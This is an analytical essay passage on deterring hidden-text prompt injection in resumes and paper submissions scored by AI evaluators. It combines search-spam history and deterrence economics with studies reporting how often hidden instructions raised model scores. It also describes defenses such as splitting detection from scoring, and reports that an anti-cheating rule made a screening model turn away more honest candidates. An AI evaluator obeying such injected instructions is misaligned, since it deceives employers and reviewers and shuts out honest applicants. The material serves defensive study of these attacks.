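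Google had already made this distinction in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), where it insisted that a section that stops benefiting from the rest of its site has not been demoted. In its current rules for Europe, Google goes further and promises not to rank a page lower because of the separation itself or an earlier manual action under the policy. An employer that says it merely ignores hidden text should make a similar promise, because it is not really ignoring the text if it leaves the word "manipulation" in the applicant's file for the next recruiter to read.

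The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed what he called the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers" (*Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Google keeps the policy and says that applying the Digital Markets Act too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. The dispute is weak evidence against penalizing hidden text, because a newspaper can have an ordinary business reason for publishing a partner's coupons, while it is hard to think of one for addressing ChatGPT in white text.

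Google's reviewers can also separate a section from its host by mistake. They consider the section's design, its quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears on other sites, but no single factor settles the question. If they misjudge a coupon section that the newspaper's own editors carefully selected, it loses 30 points it deserved. The appeal process therefore matters, and Google has improved that too. It promises European sites quicker answers with more detailed reasons, and eligible sites that still disagree can go to mediation.

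Google has also set up an accidental experiment by penalizing borrowed content outside Europe while merely separating it from the host site within Europe. If publishers with mostly European readers start to host more of this content than publishers elsewhere, the penalty was probably deterring some of it.

### What carries over to people

Google's software ignores most link spam, and its employees decide on the rarer penalties. An employer or a conference could reasonably divide the work the same way, but someone would need to be able to restore text that turned out to be legitimate.

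The history of links also suggests how to treat material that the person being judged doesn't control. Some AI evaluators search the web for information about a candidate. If one of them finds a page with hidden text calling Maria Lopez the best accountant in Texas, the text may have come from Maria, an admirer, or an enemy who wanted her to be blamed for it. The evaluator should ignore the text and use the rest of the evidence. Hidden text in a resume that she uploaded herself is more like white text on a company's own website, so the case for a penalty is stronger.

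But an appeal after the penalty is less useful for a job application, which may last a week, than for a website, which lasts for years. Penney could clean up, appeal and regain its search ranking after 90 days. By the time a rejected applicant proves that the hidden text came from her template, somebody else has the job, so only a hearing before the decision would help her much. Authors are somewhere in between, since they can usually submit a rejected paper to another conference a few months later.

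A repair is also weaker evidence of reform when it comes from an applicant. BMW had to take down a large number of pages, and Google could check every day that they stayed down. An applicant can delete a sentence hidden in white text in a second, which shows only that he knows he was caught, and the employer may never see another resume from him.

Employers also have less to lose from their own mistakes than search engines do. When Google removed BMW, people who searched for BMW noticed. An employer that wrongly rejects one of 500 applicants will probably hire another good one and never learn of the mistake. The employer can therefore carry out its threats more easily, since it loses little by rejecting a talented cheat. But it also has little reason of its own to be careful with the innocent, so applicants need a rule to protect them.

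### Should the AI evaluator mark down an attempt it notices?

A search engine's ranking software and its spam team are separate, but a language model that reads a resume may do both jobs at once. If the hidden text is still in the file, the model might follow it, ignore it, or classify it as an attempt to cheat and lower the score, which would penalize the applicant without anyone at the company having decided to do so.

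Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidelines for how their models should treat instructions inside documents. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should treat such instructions as information, not as orders. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't simply follow them, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to carry out the user's wishes. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent, text in attached files has no authority by default, and the model should also treat instructions there as information.

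Both documents specify whose orders the model should follow, but not how many points a resume should lose for containing an order. "Information" could reasonably include the applicant's attempt to influence the score, and a human recruiter who saw the white text would certainly consider it. For a job in compliance, a model that detected the attempt but did not report it would be withholding something the employer wants to know.

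The employer needs to know about the attempt, but it doesn't need to find out through the score. One problem with lowering the score is that the model often can't tell whether the text was hidden, because it never sees the colors, and it can't tell who wrote the text. An AI reviewer that marked down every paper containing instructions to AI would have punished ICML authors for prompts that the organizers had planted in their papers. It might also punish a security researcher for quoting an attack.

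A model may also penalize manipulation inconsistently. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 75, and two applicants who each deserve 80 have copied the same hidden sentence. The model detects the sentence half the time and deducts 10 points when it does. One applicant may score 80 and get an interview while the other scores 70 and doesn't. The employer can't defend the difference and may not know about it. Switching to a newer model could change the size of the penalty even if nobody rewrites the policy.

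The applicant can also be penalized twice for the same attempt. A model lowers the score because of the hidden text, and then a recruiter sees both the low score and a flag and treats them as two separate reasons to reject. In the earlier example with 10,000 applicants, a proven attempt lowered the chance that an applicant was strong from 25 percent to 10. Counting the same attempt twice would lower it to less than 4 percent, even though the recruiter has learned nothing new. If the company also has a fixed penalty for hidden text, the applicant is penalized a third time.

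An employer could tell the model to report any attempt at manipulation and ignore it when scoring. That is better than saying nothing, but it may not work reliably, because the model, like a juror told to disregard testimony, may still be influenced by what it has read. Splitting the task is safer. One program looks for suspicious text, copies it into a separate report and removes it from the file. A second model, which never sees the report, scores what is left. A person then reads the report, restores anything the first program removed by mistake, and decides whether the rules call for a penalty.

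This costs a little more, and it fails when the first program misses something, so the scoring model should still be told to report an attempt without acting on it. If it reports one, the employer can remove the text and run the scoring again from the start.

There is little direct evidence on how often models lower a score when they notice an attempt to manipulate it. Experiments on hidden instructions have mostly measured how much the average score rises. If the average doesn't change, the model may have ignored the text every time, or it may have helped some applicants and hurt others by adding 10 points in half the runs and taking off 10 in the other half.

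An employer could test this with a few hundred old resumes. It would make three copies of each, one with a hidden instruction, one with a harmless sentence of the same length, and one unchanged. The model would then score every copy 20 times and explain its scores. Comparing the copies with the harmless sentence to the unchanged ones would show how much the added length alone changes scores. For the copies with the hidden instruction, the employer would check how widely the scores vary and whether they are lower when the explanation mentions the attempt. It would then repeat the test after instructing the model to leave attempts out of the score. If the scores still drop when the model mentions an attempt, the employer's instruction isn't working, and it needs to remove the hidden text before the model sees it.

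## Setting the size of the penalty

A penalty deters manipulation only if it outweighs the gain from an attempt, so the first step in setting its size is to measure how much hidden text changes an evaluator's scores. Researchers have measured this in peer review and hiring, with results ranging from no effect to near-certain acceptance.

### How much an attempt gains

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten language models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, with and without a short hidden request for high scores. GPT-5 mini recommended accepting 54 percent of the untouched papers and 100 percent of those containing the request. The request barely changed the acceptance rates of three open models. Llama 3.1's, for example, rose from 14 to 17 percent. But these models also kept giving scores that didn't exist on the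 review form, so they may have been bad at following instructions, including the hidden ones.

Authors had almost nothing to gain from manipulating several of the commercial models, which already rated papers highly. Without any hidden request, Mistral Medium recommended accepting 99 percent of the papers, although human reviewers had given positive scores only 43 percent of the time. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly small effect when it tested a prompt that authors had actually hidden in preprints. GPT-4o reviewed two rejected papers, five times each. With the prompt, the average rating of one rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and the other stayed at 8.

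The effect is much larger when the reviews start out harsh. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (2026), a study in JAMA Network Open, used four versions of a urology paper, three of them with a deliberate flaw. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed each version 30 times under every combination of conditions. According to *Invisible Text Injection*, which appears to be the preprint of the same study, hidden text raised the acceptance rate from 0 to nearly 100 percent. It also made the models worse at finding the flaws.

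Those three models are now old. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, some of them released in 2026, on 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. They concentrated on papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10. With Gemini 3 Flash, one hidden instruction raised around two thirds of these to 8 or more. With GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, it raised only about 2 percent. GPT-5.4 did list fewer criticisms for roughly a third of the papers, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. Companies have released newer models since then, so these figures are out of date too. An evaluator has to test the model it uses, and test again whenever it switches to another.

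The penalty also has to deter authors whose papers would otherwise score below 8, so it should be based on their gain rather than the average gain across all papers. Gemini 3 Flash gave 87 percent of the ICLR 2025 papers at least 8 without the hidden instruction. The instruction lifted 63 percent of the rest to that level, which would bring the total to about 95 percent, an average gain of eight percentage points. For the author of a paper that would otherwise have scored below 8, the chance of reaching 8 rises from zero to 63 percent.

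*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on models that screen job candidates, using a benchmark built from LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. Models classified 150 pairings of a candidate and a job as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack counted as successful if it moved the candidate up at least one class. The most effective type of attack succeeded 97.5 percent of the time against GPT-4o mini, while hidden keywords succeeded only 6.6 percent of the time. About 95 percent of all attacks succeeded against GPT-5 mini when it was set to reason as little as possible, and about 20 percent when it was set to reason at length.

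Hidden keywords were the least effective type against most of the models, but they made up most of the hidden text in the hireEZ resumes. Many applicants are apparently risking rejection for a trick that has little effect on a language model, although it may still work on older matching software.

The most useful figures for setting a penalty come from a small part of the same study. Three people with hiring experience all judged 19 of the pairings unsuitable. The models rated 5.3 percent of these candidates as at least a potential match when there was no attack. Under attack, that rose to 42.2 percent, averaged over all models and attack types.

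### Why the last cheat gains the most

The gain also depends on what the other applicants do. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job, after adding either a sentence of praise or an outright instruction to some of the resumes. Neither addition contained new qualifications or needed to be hidden to have an effect.

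When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one resume contained the praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by an average of 4.2 places. GPT-4o mini moved the candidate up by 0.6 places for praise and 2.4 for an instruction. Baxi and colleagues then gave half the candidates ten years of experience and the other half five. When only one resume contained an instruction, DeepSeek moved that candidate up by 6.5 places if they had five years of experience and by 2 if they had ten, partly because the more experienced candidate started nearer the top.

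As more of the equally qualified candidates added the text, it helped each of them less. With DeepSeek, the benefit had almost disappeared when eight of the ten added it.

Deterrence is harder because an applicant gains more from cheating when fewer others cheat. Suppose an employer interviews three of ten equal candidates, giving each a 30 percent chance. If all ten cheat, each still has a 30 percent chance, so cheating gains them nothing. If a penalty then deters nine of them, the tenth may be almost sure of an interview, a gain of nearly 70 percentage points. An employer that bases its penalty on a pool where everyone cheats will therefore set it too low. It should assume that each applicant expects to be the only one cheating.

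### Adding a loss for those who get caught

In the earlier signaling model, an applicant caught cheating lost only the job. Let F be any further loss, expressed as a multiple of the value of passing. If F is 0.5, an applicant who is caught loses the job plus an additional amount equal to half the value of passing.

An applicant who tries passes with probability (1 − p)q₁ and suffers the extra loss with probability p. Trying is no better than honesty when

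(1 − p)q₁ − pF ≤ q₀

which is the same as

p ≥ (q₁ − q₀)/(q₁ + F)

The numerator is what the applicant gains from the trick. The denominator is how much worse off the applicant is when caught than when undetected, since a caught applicant loses the chance q₁ and also incurs F.

The weak candidate from the earlier example can raise his chance from 5 to 10 percent, and the strong one can raise hers from 50 to 55. This is how often the employer has to catch attempts to deter each of them:

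| Extra loss F | Detection that deters the weak candidate | Detection that deters the strong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 7.7% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 3.2% |

A small penalty has a large effect on the weak candidate because he has little to lose without it. If he is rejected, he loses only a 10 percent chance of passing. A penalty of 0.1 doubles that loss, so half the detection rate is enough to deter him. The strong candidate already stands to lose a 55 percent chance, so the same penalty barely changes her decision.

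A large penalty also makes an attempt less informative about a candidate's ability. With no extra loss, only weak candidates try when the probability of detection is between 9 and 50 percent, so an attempt in that range is good evidence of weakness. With F at 1, the range shrinks to between 3.2 and 4.5 percent. At almost any realistic detection probability, neither weak nor strong candidates would then knowingly take the risk. The people an employer still catches will mostly be those who hadn't heard of the penalty or misjudged the odds, and there is less reason to think they are worse at the job.

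The formula also shows how large F has to be once the other figures are known:

F ≥ (q₁ − q₀)/p − q₁

For the unsuitable candidates in the study by Mu and colleagues, q₀ is 0.053 and q₁ is 0.422. If rejection is the only consequence, an employer has to catch 87 percent of attempts to deter them. hireEZ's two detectors agreed on 71 percent of the known attempts. At that rate, an extra loss of about a tenth of what passing is worth would be enough. If the employer caught only one attempt in ten, the extra loss would have to be about 3.3 times what passing is worth.

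In the medical experiment, hidden text took papers from no chance of acceptance to near-certain acceptance. Rejection alone could never deter an author whose paper had no chance, because the journal would have rejected it anyway. If cheating is detected 71 percent of the time, an F of about 0.4 would deter that author.

These numbers are small, so an evaluator with decent detection probably doesn't need a severe penalty, but it must be able to impose some penalty. A court can fine a lawyer, but an employer can do little to penalize an applicant beyond refusing to consider that person again.

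### How much checking is enough

Strategic classification is the study of how to score people who can change what the scorer sees. In most of this research, the evaluator controls only the scoring rule, so it can respond to an easily faked item only by giving it less weight or dropping it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) has the evaluator choose the scoring rule together with a checking policy, which sets how often to check each item and how harshly to penalize a fake.

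The running example is a lender that scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. Applicants can raise their income or overstate it. They can earn the credential but not forge it, and they can misreport their assets but not increase them. One applicant is a point short of a loan that is worth 1 to him. Earning the credential would cost him 0.6 and raising his income 0.8, but overstating his income would cost only 0.3, and overstating his assets 0.2. If the lender catches him, he ends up at −1, which is 2 worse than getting the loan.

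If the lender catches 5 percent of fakes, the risk adds 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, to the cost of each one. Inflating his assets then costs 0.3 in total, less than his other options, so he does that. If the lender catches 40 percent, the risk adds 0.8. Inflating his assets then costs 1.0 and inflating his income costs 1.1, so he earns the credential instead, which costs 0.6.

The general rule is that a fake stops paying when

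detection probability × severity ≥ what the fake saves

Severity here is how much worse off the applicant is if caught than if accepted, which is q₁ + F in the earlier formula. Inflating his assets saves him 0.4 compared with earning the credential. With a severity of 2, catching 20 percent of those fakes (0.4 / 2) is enough to deter him, so a 40 percent detection rate is twice what the lender needs in his case.

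The lender has to check income as well as assets. If it raised detection to 20 percent for assets but left it at 5 percent for income, the applicant would inflate his income at a total cost of 0.4, which is still less than the cost of the credential. Similarly, an employer that looks only for hidden instructions may get more hidden keywords.

Some applicants have no honest way to qualify. If this one could neither earn the credential nor really raise his income, inflating the assets would gain him 0.8, and the lender would have to catch 40 percent of fakes to stop him. That would still protect the lender, but he would give up instead of improving.

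People also differ in how much they lose when caught. Someone with a professional reputation might face a severity of 4, so a 10 percent chance of detection would offset a saving of 0.4. Someone who can apply elsewhere might face a severity of 1, so the chance would have to be 40 percent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an evaluator with a single checking rate should usually leave some people undeterred, because deterring those with the least to lose would require too much checking. Some remaining cheating therefore doesn't prove that a policy has failed.

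### When more checking harms only the honest

Checks also catch honest people by mistake. Suppose 1,000 people apply for places that are worth 1 to each of them, and half are qualified. The others can fake a qualification, which uses up 0.2 of that value, so each stands to gain 0.8. The penalty has a severity of 20, perhaps because anyone caught loses access to the whole profession. For every 10 percentage points added to the detection rate, the evaluator wrongly flags another 1 percent of honest applicants.

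A detection rate of 4 percent is enough to deter the fakes, since the expected penalty is 0.04 × 20, or 0.8. At that rate, the evaluator wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the 500 qualified people, which is two people. Raising detection to 40 percent deters nobody else, because nobody was still faking, but it wrongly flags 20 qualified people. Above 50 percent, an honest applicant faces more than a 5 percent risk of losing 20. That expected loss is greater than the value of the place, so all the qualified applicants stop applying.

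In this model, accuracy is highest at the exact point where faking stops being worthwhile, as long as the deterrence outweighs the few false accusations needed to achieve it. The cutoff is sharp because every cheat has the same amount to gain. When Ebrahimi and Franceschetti simulated a population with varied gains, they still found a single best level of checking, with worse results on either side.

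Good detectors make honest people much less likely to stay away. Acting on any flag from the hireEZ detectors would accuse about one honest applicant in 400. Even with a severity of 20, an honest applicant's expected loss is only 0.05, but that is enough to deter her if another employer offers a job worth 96 percent as much. Honest people with the best alternatives are the first to stay away, and they are often the ones an employer most wants.

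Adding one rule to an AI evaluator's instructions can make it reject more honest candidates. Mu and colleagues told a model to classify anyone who was trying to cheat as "no match". The rule reduced the success rate of attacks by about 10 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of honest candidates the model accepted from 46.2 to 33.7 percent.

In a pool of 10,000 applicants with 100 attempts, those rates would mean about ten fewer successful attempts and more than 1,200 honest people turned away. The model doesn't report when it treats a resume as an attack, so neither the applicants nor the employer would know. Mu and colleagues also trained a model to recognize and report instructions that didn't belong in a document. Acceptance of honest candidates still fell to 35.9 percent with this defense, and to 26.8 percent with both defenses together. An employer that tests a defense only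 on resumes containing attacks would miss this drop.

### Rare and severe, or frequent and mild

Deterrence depends on the detection rate multiplied by the severity of the penalty, so an evaluator can make up for a lower detection rate with a harsher penalty. In the example with 500 qualified applicants, the product has to be 0.8, which the evaluator can reach with 4 percent detection and a severity of 20 or with 20 percent detection and a severity of 4.

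Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a self-interested firm will choose the harshest penalty it can. Checks cost the firm money, and each false flag may lose it a good applicant. It can reduce both losses by checking less, and maintain deterrence by raising the penalty. The firm does not factor in what happens to the people it wrongly accuses.

A social planner, meaning someone who counts everybody's losses, includes the harm to those people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that this harm grows faster than the penalty does. In their worked case it is proportional to half the square of severity:

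| | Harsh policy | Mild policy |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 4% | 20% |
| Severity | 20 | 4 |
| Honest people wrongly accused | 2 | 10 |
| Harm to each | 200 | 8 |
| Total harm | 400 | 80 |

The harsh policy accuses a fifth as many innocent people, but it does five times as much harm to them in total. The planner also has to pay for the extra checks, so the best severity balances the two:

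best severity = √(2(qα + c)/(κqα))

Here q is the share of applicants who are qualified, α is the rate of false flags relative to correct ones, c is the cost of checking, and κ is the weight the planner gives to the harm. If q is 0.5, α is 0.1, c is 0.05 and κ is 0.25, the best severity is 4, as in the mild policy.

The gain from cheating doesn't appear in this formula. If a new trick doubled the gain, the planner would keep severity at 4 and raise detection from 20 to 40 percent. When conferences and employers are alarmed, they tend to raise the penalty instead, because announcing a harsher one is quicker than building a better detector.

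The firm and the planner disagree because of the assumption that harm grows faster than the penalty. An honest applicant's expected loss is 0.08 under both policies, from either a 2 percent risk of losing 4 or a 0.4 percent risk of losing 20. If harm were proportional to the penalty, the two policies would do equal harm, and the planner would also choose the harsh one because it needs fewer checks.

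The assumption is plausible for careers, though. Someone who loses one application can send another the next day, but a doctoral student barred from every major conference may have to leave the field, which is far worse than losing five papers.

Economists have argued about this trade-off since 1968, when Gary Becker analyzed crime as a choice in which people weigh the gain against the expected punishment. On that view, a state can save money on police by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later gave reasons to keep fines below the maximum possible. One is that most people dislike risk, so a small chance of ruin hurts them more than a larger chance of a modest loss. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti present their result as the same trade-off, applied to honest applicants whom a classifier has wrongly flagged.

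Very harsh penalties have two other weaknesses that the model leaves out. First, they leave no room for a harsher penalty for worse conduct. If hiding the word "Python" brings the same lifelong exclusion as hiding a fictitious degree, an applicant who has decided to hide something risks no further penalty by hiding the degree. Second, very harsh penalties are hard to carry out. ICML's organizers let papers with hidden prompts stay in the 2025 conference partly because rejection seemed too severe so close to the event. Authors who expect such reluctance will take the threat less seriously.

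An employer resembles the firm in the model, because it rarely learns about the good applicants it wrongly rejects. Conference organizers are closer to the planner, because they are researchers who submit papers under the same rules. One remedy for the difference between the firm and the planner is to cap the penalty. If the cap were a severity of 4, a firm that always chooses the maximum would have to catch 20 percent of fakes to keep the same deterrence. Outsiders can also enforce a cap more easily than a detection rate, because anyone can read the penalty in a policy.

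### Correcting the score without a penalty

An evaluator can make attempts at manipulation less rewarding without punishing anyone. The simplest way is to check some submissions and correct the scores of those that contain manipulation. As with the links that Google ignores, this deters people only if the trick takes money or effort, and hidden text takes almost no money or effort to add.

Correction still limits the damage, and the employer can correct on weaker evidence than it needs for a penalty, because a mistaken correction usually does much less harm than a mistaken penalty. For example, the employer could remove text that one detector flags and reserve penalties for cases that a person has confirmed.

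### Declining to decide

An AI evaluator can also pass cases it isn't sure about to a person instead of judging them. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) prove in *When In Doubt, Abstain* that having this option never leaves the evaluator worse off if it uses the option well, because it can always choose not to use it.

They also show how abstaining can discourage manipulation. In the earlier example, an employer wanted everyone with a true score of at least 50, and a pass mark of 70 kept out unqualified candidates who were willing to fake up to 20 points. Abstaining works similarly. The software automatically accepts candidates at 70 or above, rejects those below 30 and holds everyone in between. The drawback is that the employer has to deal with the held candidates between 30 and 50.

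This result doesn't carry over well to hidden instructions, because it depends on faking being difficult. In Alkarmi and colleagues' example, abstaining gives the employer no advantage if candidates can move themselves across the entire scale. They also assume that a candidate gets nothing from being held, but in hiring, a held resume goes to a recruiter, which is often what someone who hides keywords wants.

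### Choosing the evaluator at random

An employer could use several screening models and pick one at random for each applicant. In Geary and Gouk (2025), *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, the evaluator announces the mix in advance, but applicants don't know which model will judge them. The best mix is never worse than the best single model, since a mix can put all its weight on one model. It can be better when an applicant can manage to fool one model but not all of them, because fooling one then works only some of the time and may no longer be worth the effort.

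In one artificial example, the best single rule misclassified 43 percent of cases, while an even mix of two rules misclassified 34 percent. On three real datasets, mixing two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. Adding more trees helped little.

Randomizing also stays effective longer than secrecy. An evaluator that hides which model it uses can do well at first, but Geary and Gouk found that this advantage disappears once applicants pool a small number of observations. Job seekers already share such observations on social media. Pooling doesn't help against a random draw, because there is no fixed answer to discover.

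Against hidden text, choosing the model at random works best alongside a penalty. Suppose a trick raises the weak candidate's chance from 5 to 10 percent with one model and does nothing with the other. Choosing each model half the time cuts his average gain from 5 points to 2.5. If F is 0.4, the detection rate needed to deter him then falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If one model resists manipulation and is otherwise just as good, the employer should use it every time.

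Without a penalty, randomizing acceptance is a poor defense against easy manipulation. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider a case in which anyone can fake the maximum score. Faking it lowers a person's utility by 0.2, and being accepted raises it by 1. To make faking unprofitable by randomizing alone, the evaluator could accept no more than 20 percent of the people with the top score, so it would turn away at least 80 percent of those who earned it. As the utility lost by faking approaches zero, so does the share of qualified people the evaluator can accept.

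Honest applicants might reasonably object to drawing a model at random as well, because their results would depend heavily on luck. When Mu and colleagues gave three models the same 463 pairings with no manipulation, DeepSeek's model accepted 80 percent of the candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 20 percent. All three models agreed on only 21 percent of the cases.

### Giving manipulable material less weight

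Evaluators should ignore hidden text, and they lose little by doing so. It is harder to decide how much weight to give visible material that is informative but easy to inflate, such as a long list of skills or a glowing personal summary. Baxi and colleagues recommend relying less on free-form self-promotion and looking more closely at candidates near the cutoff, where a small boost can change the outcome.

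Frankel and Kartik argue that an evaluator should give a measure that people can game even less weight than its own data seem to justify. In their example, an evaluator that has never faced gaming finds that an extra point on some measure predicts an extra point of quality, so it gives the measure a weight of 1. People then start gaming the measure, and an extra point predicts less quality. The evaluator keeps lowering the weight until it reaches 0.7, where it matches the latest data. The evaluator would do better to commit to a weight of about 0.6.

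At a weight of 0.7, the evaluator is already making the best use of the data it has, so lowering the weight slightly barely reduces its accuracy. But the lower weight gives everyone less reason to game the evaluation, which makes the data more informative. For a small change, the benefit of better data is larger than the loss in accuracy.

The evaluator will then want to go back on its decision. Once people expect a weight of 0.6 and game less, the data might justify a weight of 0.75, but an employer that raises the weight will bring the gaming back. Competition adds to the temptation, because an employer that underuses a measure may lose good candidates to rivals that use it fully. Frankel and Kartik suggest that in a competitive market all evaluators may settle on a weight of 0.7 unless a government intervenes or they coordinate.

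Underweighting the skills list avoids accusing anyone, but every honest applicant with a strong list, such as someone who really has 15 relevant skills, gets a little less credit because other people lie. Alternatively, an employer can test a few of the claimed skills at interview, reject anyone who invented them, and give the list more weight again. The employer then has to run the tests, and an honest applicant may be rejected for failing one on a bad day.

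## Repeated encounters: bans, shared records and second chances

For an applicant who expects to apply to the same employer again, a ban is the extra loss F in the deterrence formula. Suppose the weak candidate from the earlier example would send the employer ten more applications, each with a 5 percent chance of passing. A ban takes away ten chances worth 0.05 each, so F is 0.5. The detection probability needed to deter him then falls from 50 percent to 0.05/(0.10 + 0.5), or about 8 percent.

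A strong candidate loses ten times as much from the same ban, because each of her later applications has a 50 percent chance of success. Her F is 5, so a detection probability of 0.9 percent is enough to deter her. Between 0.9 and 8 percent, only weak candidates try, so an attempt is still good evidence of weakness. If everybody lost a fixed 0.5 instead, that range would shrink to between 4.8 and 8 percent.

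These calculations treat every pass as equally valuable, which is reasonable for a researcher who wants all her papers accepted, but a job seeker usually needs only one job. If the weak candidate applies honestly now and ten more times, he has a 43 percent chance of passing at least once. An undetected trick now raises that to 46 percent, but if he is caught, the ban leaves him with no chance, so a detection probability of 6.5 percent is enough to make the trick not worth trying. The trick helps him less because he has ten more chances to get the one pass he needs.

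Later applications also tend to count for less than today's. The candidate may change careers, or he may simply care more about this month's rent. Let δ be the value of his next application compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, the next application counts for 90 percent, the one after it for 81 percent, and so on. A ban lasting n applications then costs him

F = 0.05 × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

| δ | Detection that deters him with a ten-application ban | Detection that deters him with a permanent ban |
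|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |

A permanent ban is a much stronger deterrent than a ten-application ban only against people who think far ahead. With δ at 0.9, all of the applicant's future applications together are worth 0.45 to him, so even a permanent ban will not deter him if the employer catches fewer than 9 percent of attempts.

### Bans already in use

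The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that runs many conferences and journals, publishes five levels of penalty in its *Penalties for Publication Violations*. Correctable mistakes bring a warning, and careless violations that do more harm bring rejection or retraction. ACM bans people for one year if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was wrong, and for two years if it was intentional or repeated. If the conduct was egregious, ACM bans the person for five years and notifies their employer.

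ACM's list of violations doesn't mention hidden prompts, but a deliberate one seems to fit the two-year level. A ban covers every ACM conference, journal, magazine and book. It also blocks accepted papers that haven't been published yet and keeps the person from reviewing.

To see how much these bans deter, suppose a researcher sends ACM five papers a year, each with a 25 percent chance of acceptance. She would lose an average of 1.25 acceptances during a one-year ban. She also has a hopeless paper that hidden text would make almost certain to be accepted, as in the medical experiment. The one-year ban deters her if ACM catches at least 44 percent of attempts. The two-year ban requires a catch rate of at least 29 percent, and the five-year ban at least 14 percent.

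ACM sometimes goes further. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* describes conference organizers who added citations of their own work to other people's papers, often without the authors' knowledge. The scheme affected over 100 papers, and ACM barred one person for 25 years and another for ten. In a milder case, a graduate student took ideas from a paper they had reviewed and didn't tell their co-authors where the ideas came from. ACM barred the student for two years, while the co-authors lost only the paper. ICML's rule on prompt injection allows much harsher treatment of co-authors who didn't know about the injection.

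The preprint server arXiv bans authors for a year if a paper contains incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check what an AI wrote, such as invented references, 404 Media reported. After the ban, another venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will post them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The rule concerns carelessness with AI, but a conference could penalize hidden prompts the same way.

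Other organizers have been less specific about how long bans last. In 2026, ICLR banned members of its community after investigating reports of collusion, threats and harassment, but it didn't announce the length of the bans. Without that information, a researcher deciding whether to risk a hidden prompt in an ICLR submission can't calculate F.

### Punishing people who may be innocent

Economists have studied the problem of noisy evidence in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so it can't tell whether a price drop comes from cheating or weak demand. The firms therefore set a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all abandon the agreement for a fixed number of periods and then return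 to it.

When the threat of a price war works, no firm cheats, so every price war starts with bad luck. The firms know this but have to fight anyway, because a firm that expected forgiveness would start cheating. Similarly, if an evaluator's bans deterred every manipulation attempt, everyone it banned would be innocent, but the attempts would come back if it stopped banning people.

That is a good reason to make the ban no longer than deterrence requires. Without discounting, a ban of three applications deters the weak candidate if the employer catches 20 percent of attempts. The ban must last eight applications if the employer catches 10 percent, and 18 if it catches 5 percent. Above 50 percent, losing the current application is enough to deter the candidate, so adding a ban would hurt honest people without deterring anyone.

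Acting on any flag from the hireEZ detectors would wrongly accuse about 0.25 percent of honest applicants. An honest person who kept applying would get one false flag per 400 applications on average. A ten-application ban after each false flag would shut her out of 10 of every 410 applications, or about 2.4 percent. A 100-application ban would shut her out of 20 percent.

A permanent blacklist that every employer shares is far worse for her. If she sends 200 applications and the errors are independent, she has a 61 percent chance (0.9975²⁰⁰) of avoiding a false flag, which leaves a 39 percent chance of permanent exclusion although she has done nothing wrong. On average she loses about 42 of the 200 applications, compared with fewer than five under the ten-application ban. If a person checked each flag and removed nine in ten of the errors, her chance of exclusion would drop to about 5 percent.

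In 1986 Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed that a cartel generally does better by reserving severe punishment for the clearest signs of cheating than by punishing ambiguous signs mildly. For an evaluator, this means first raising the standard of proof. The ban should then be the shortest that still deters, because the harm to a career can grow faster than the length of the ban.

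An employer could also wait for a second flag before banning anyone. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo explain in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* that theorists have found cooperation can become impossible when people punish after too few noisy signals. Waiting for a second flag would reduce the honest applicant's risk of a ban over 200 applications from 39 to 9 percent. Someone who hid text every time, with a 71 percent chance of detection in each application, would still have an 80 percent chance of being flagged twice within three applications. But the ban wouldn't deter someone who planned to cheat only once, so a confirmed first attempt should at least disqualify the applicant from that job.

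### When the same file causes every flag

False flags often aren't independent. If an applicant's template contains a leftover line of white text, the detector may flag her every time she uses it.

In the extreme case, one honest person in 400 has such a file and the other 399 never get a false flag. A permanent blacklist then excludes 0.25 percent of honest people after 200 applications, instead of 39 percent. But for the person with the file, the ten-application ban is as bad as the permanent one, because she waits it out, sends the same file and gets banned again. If the penalties increase with each offense, the employer will soon treat her as a persistent cheat.

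Waiting for a second flag doesn't protect her either, since it only repeats the first. An evaluator should compare the hidden text in both files before counting a repeat offense. If the words are identical and she never learned about the first flag, the two flags amount to one piece of evidence. Telling her which words the detector found would let her fix the file. If she then sends the same hidden text again, her excuse is much weaker.

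### New names

A ban works only if the evaluator recognizes the person when he comes back. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens on websites where anyone can discard a bad reputation by registering again.

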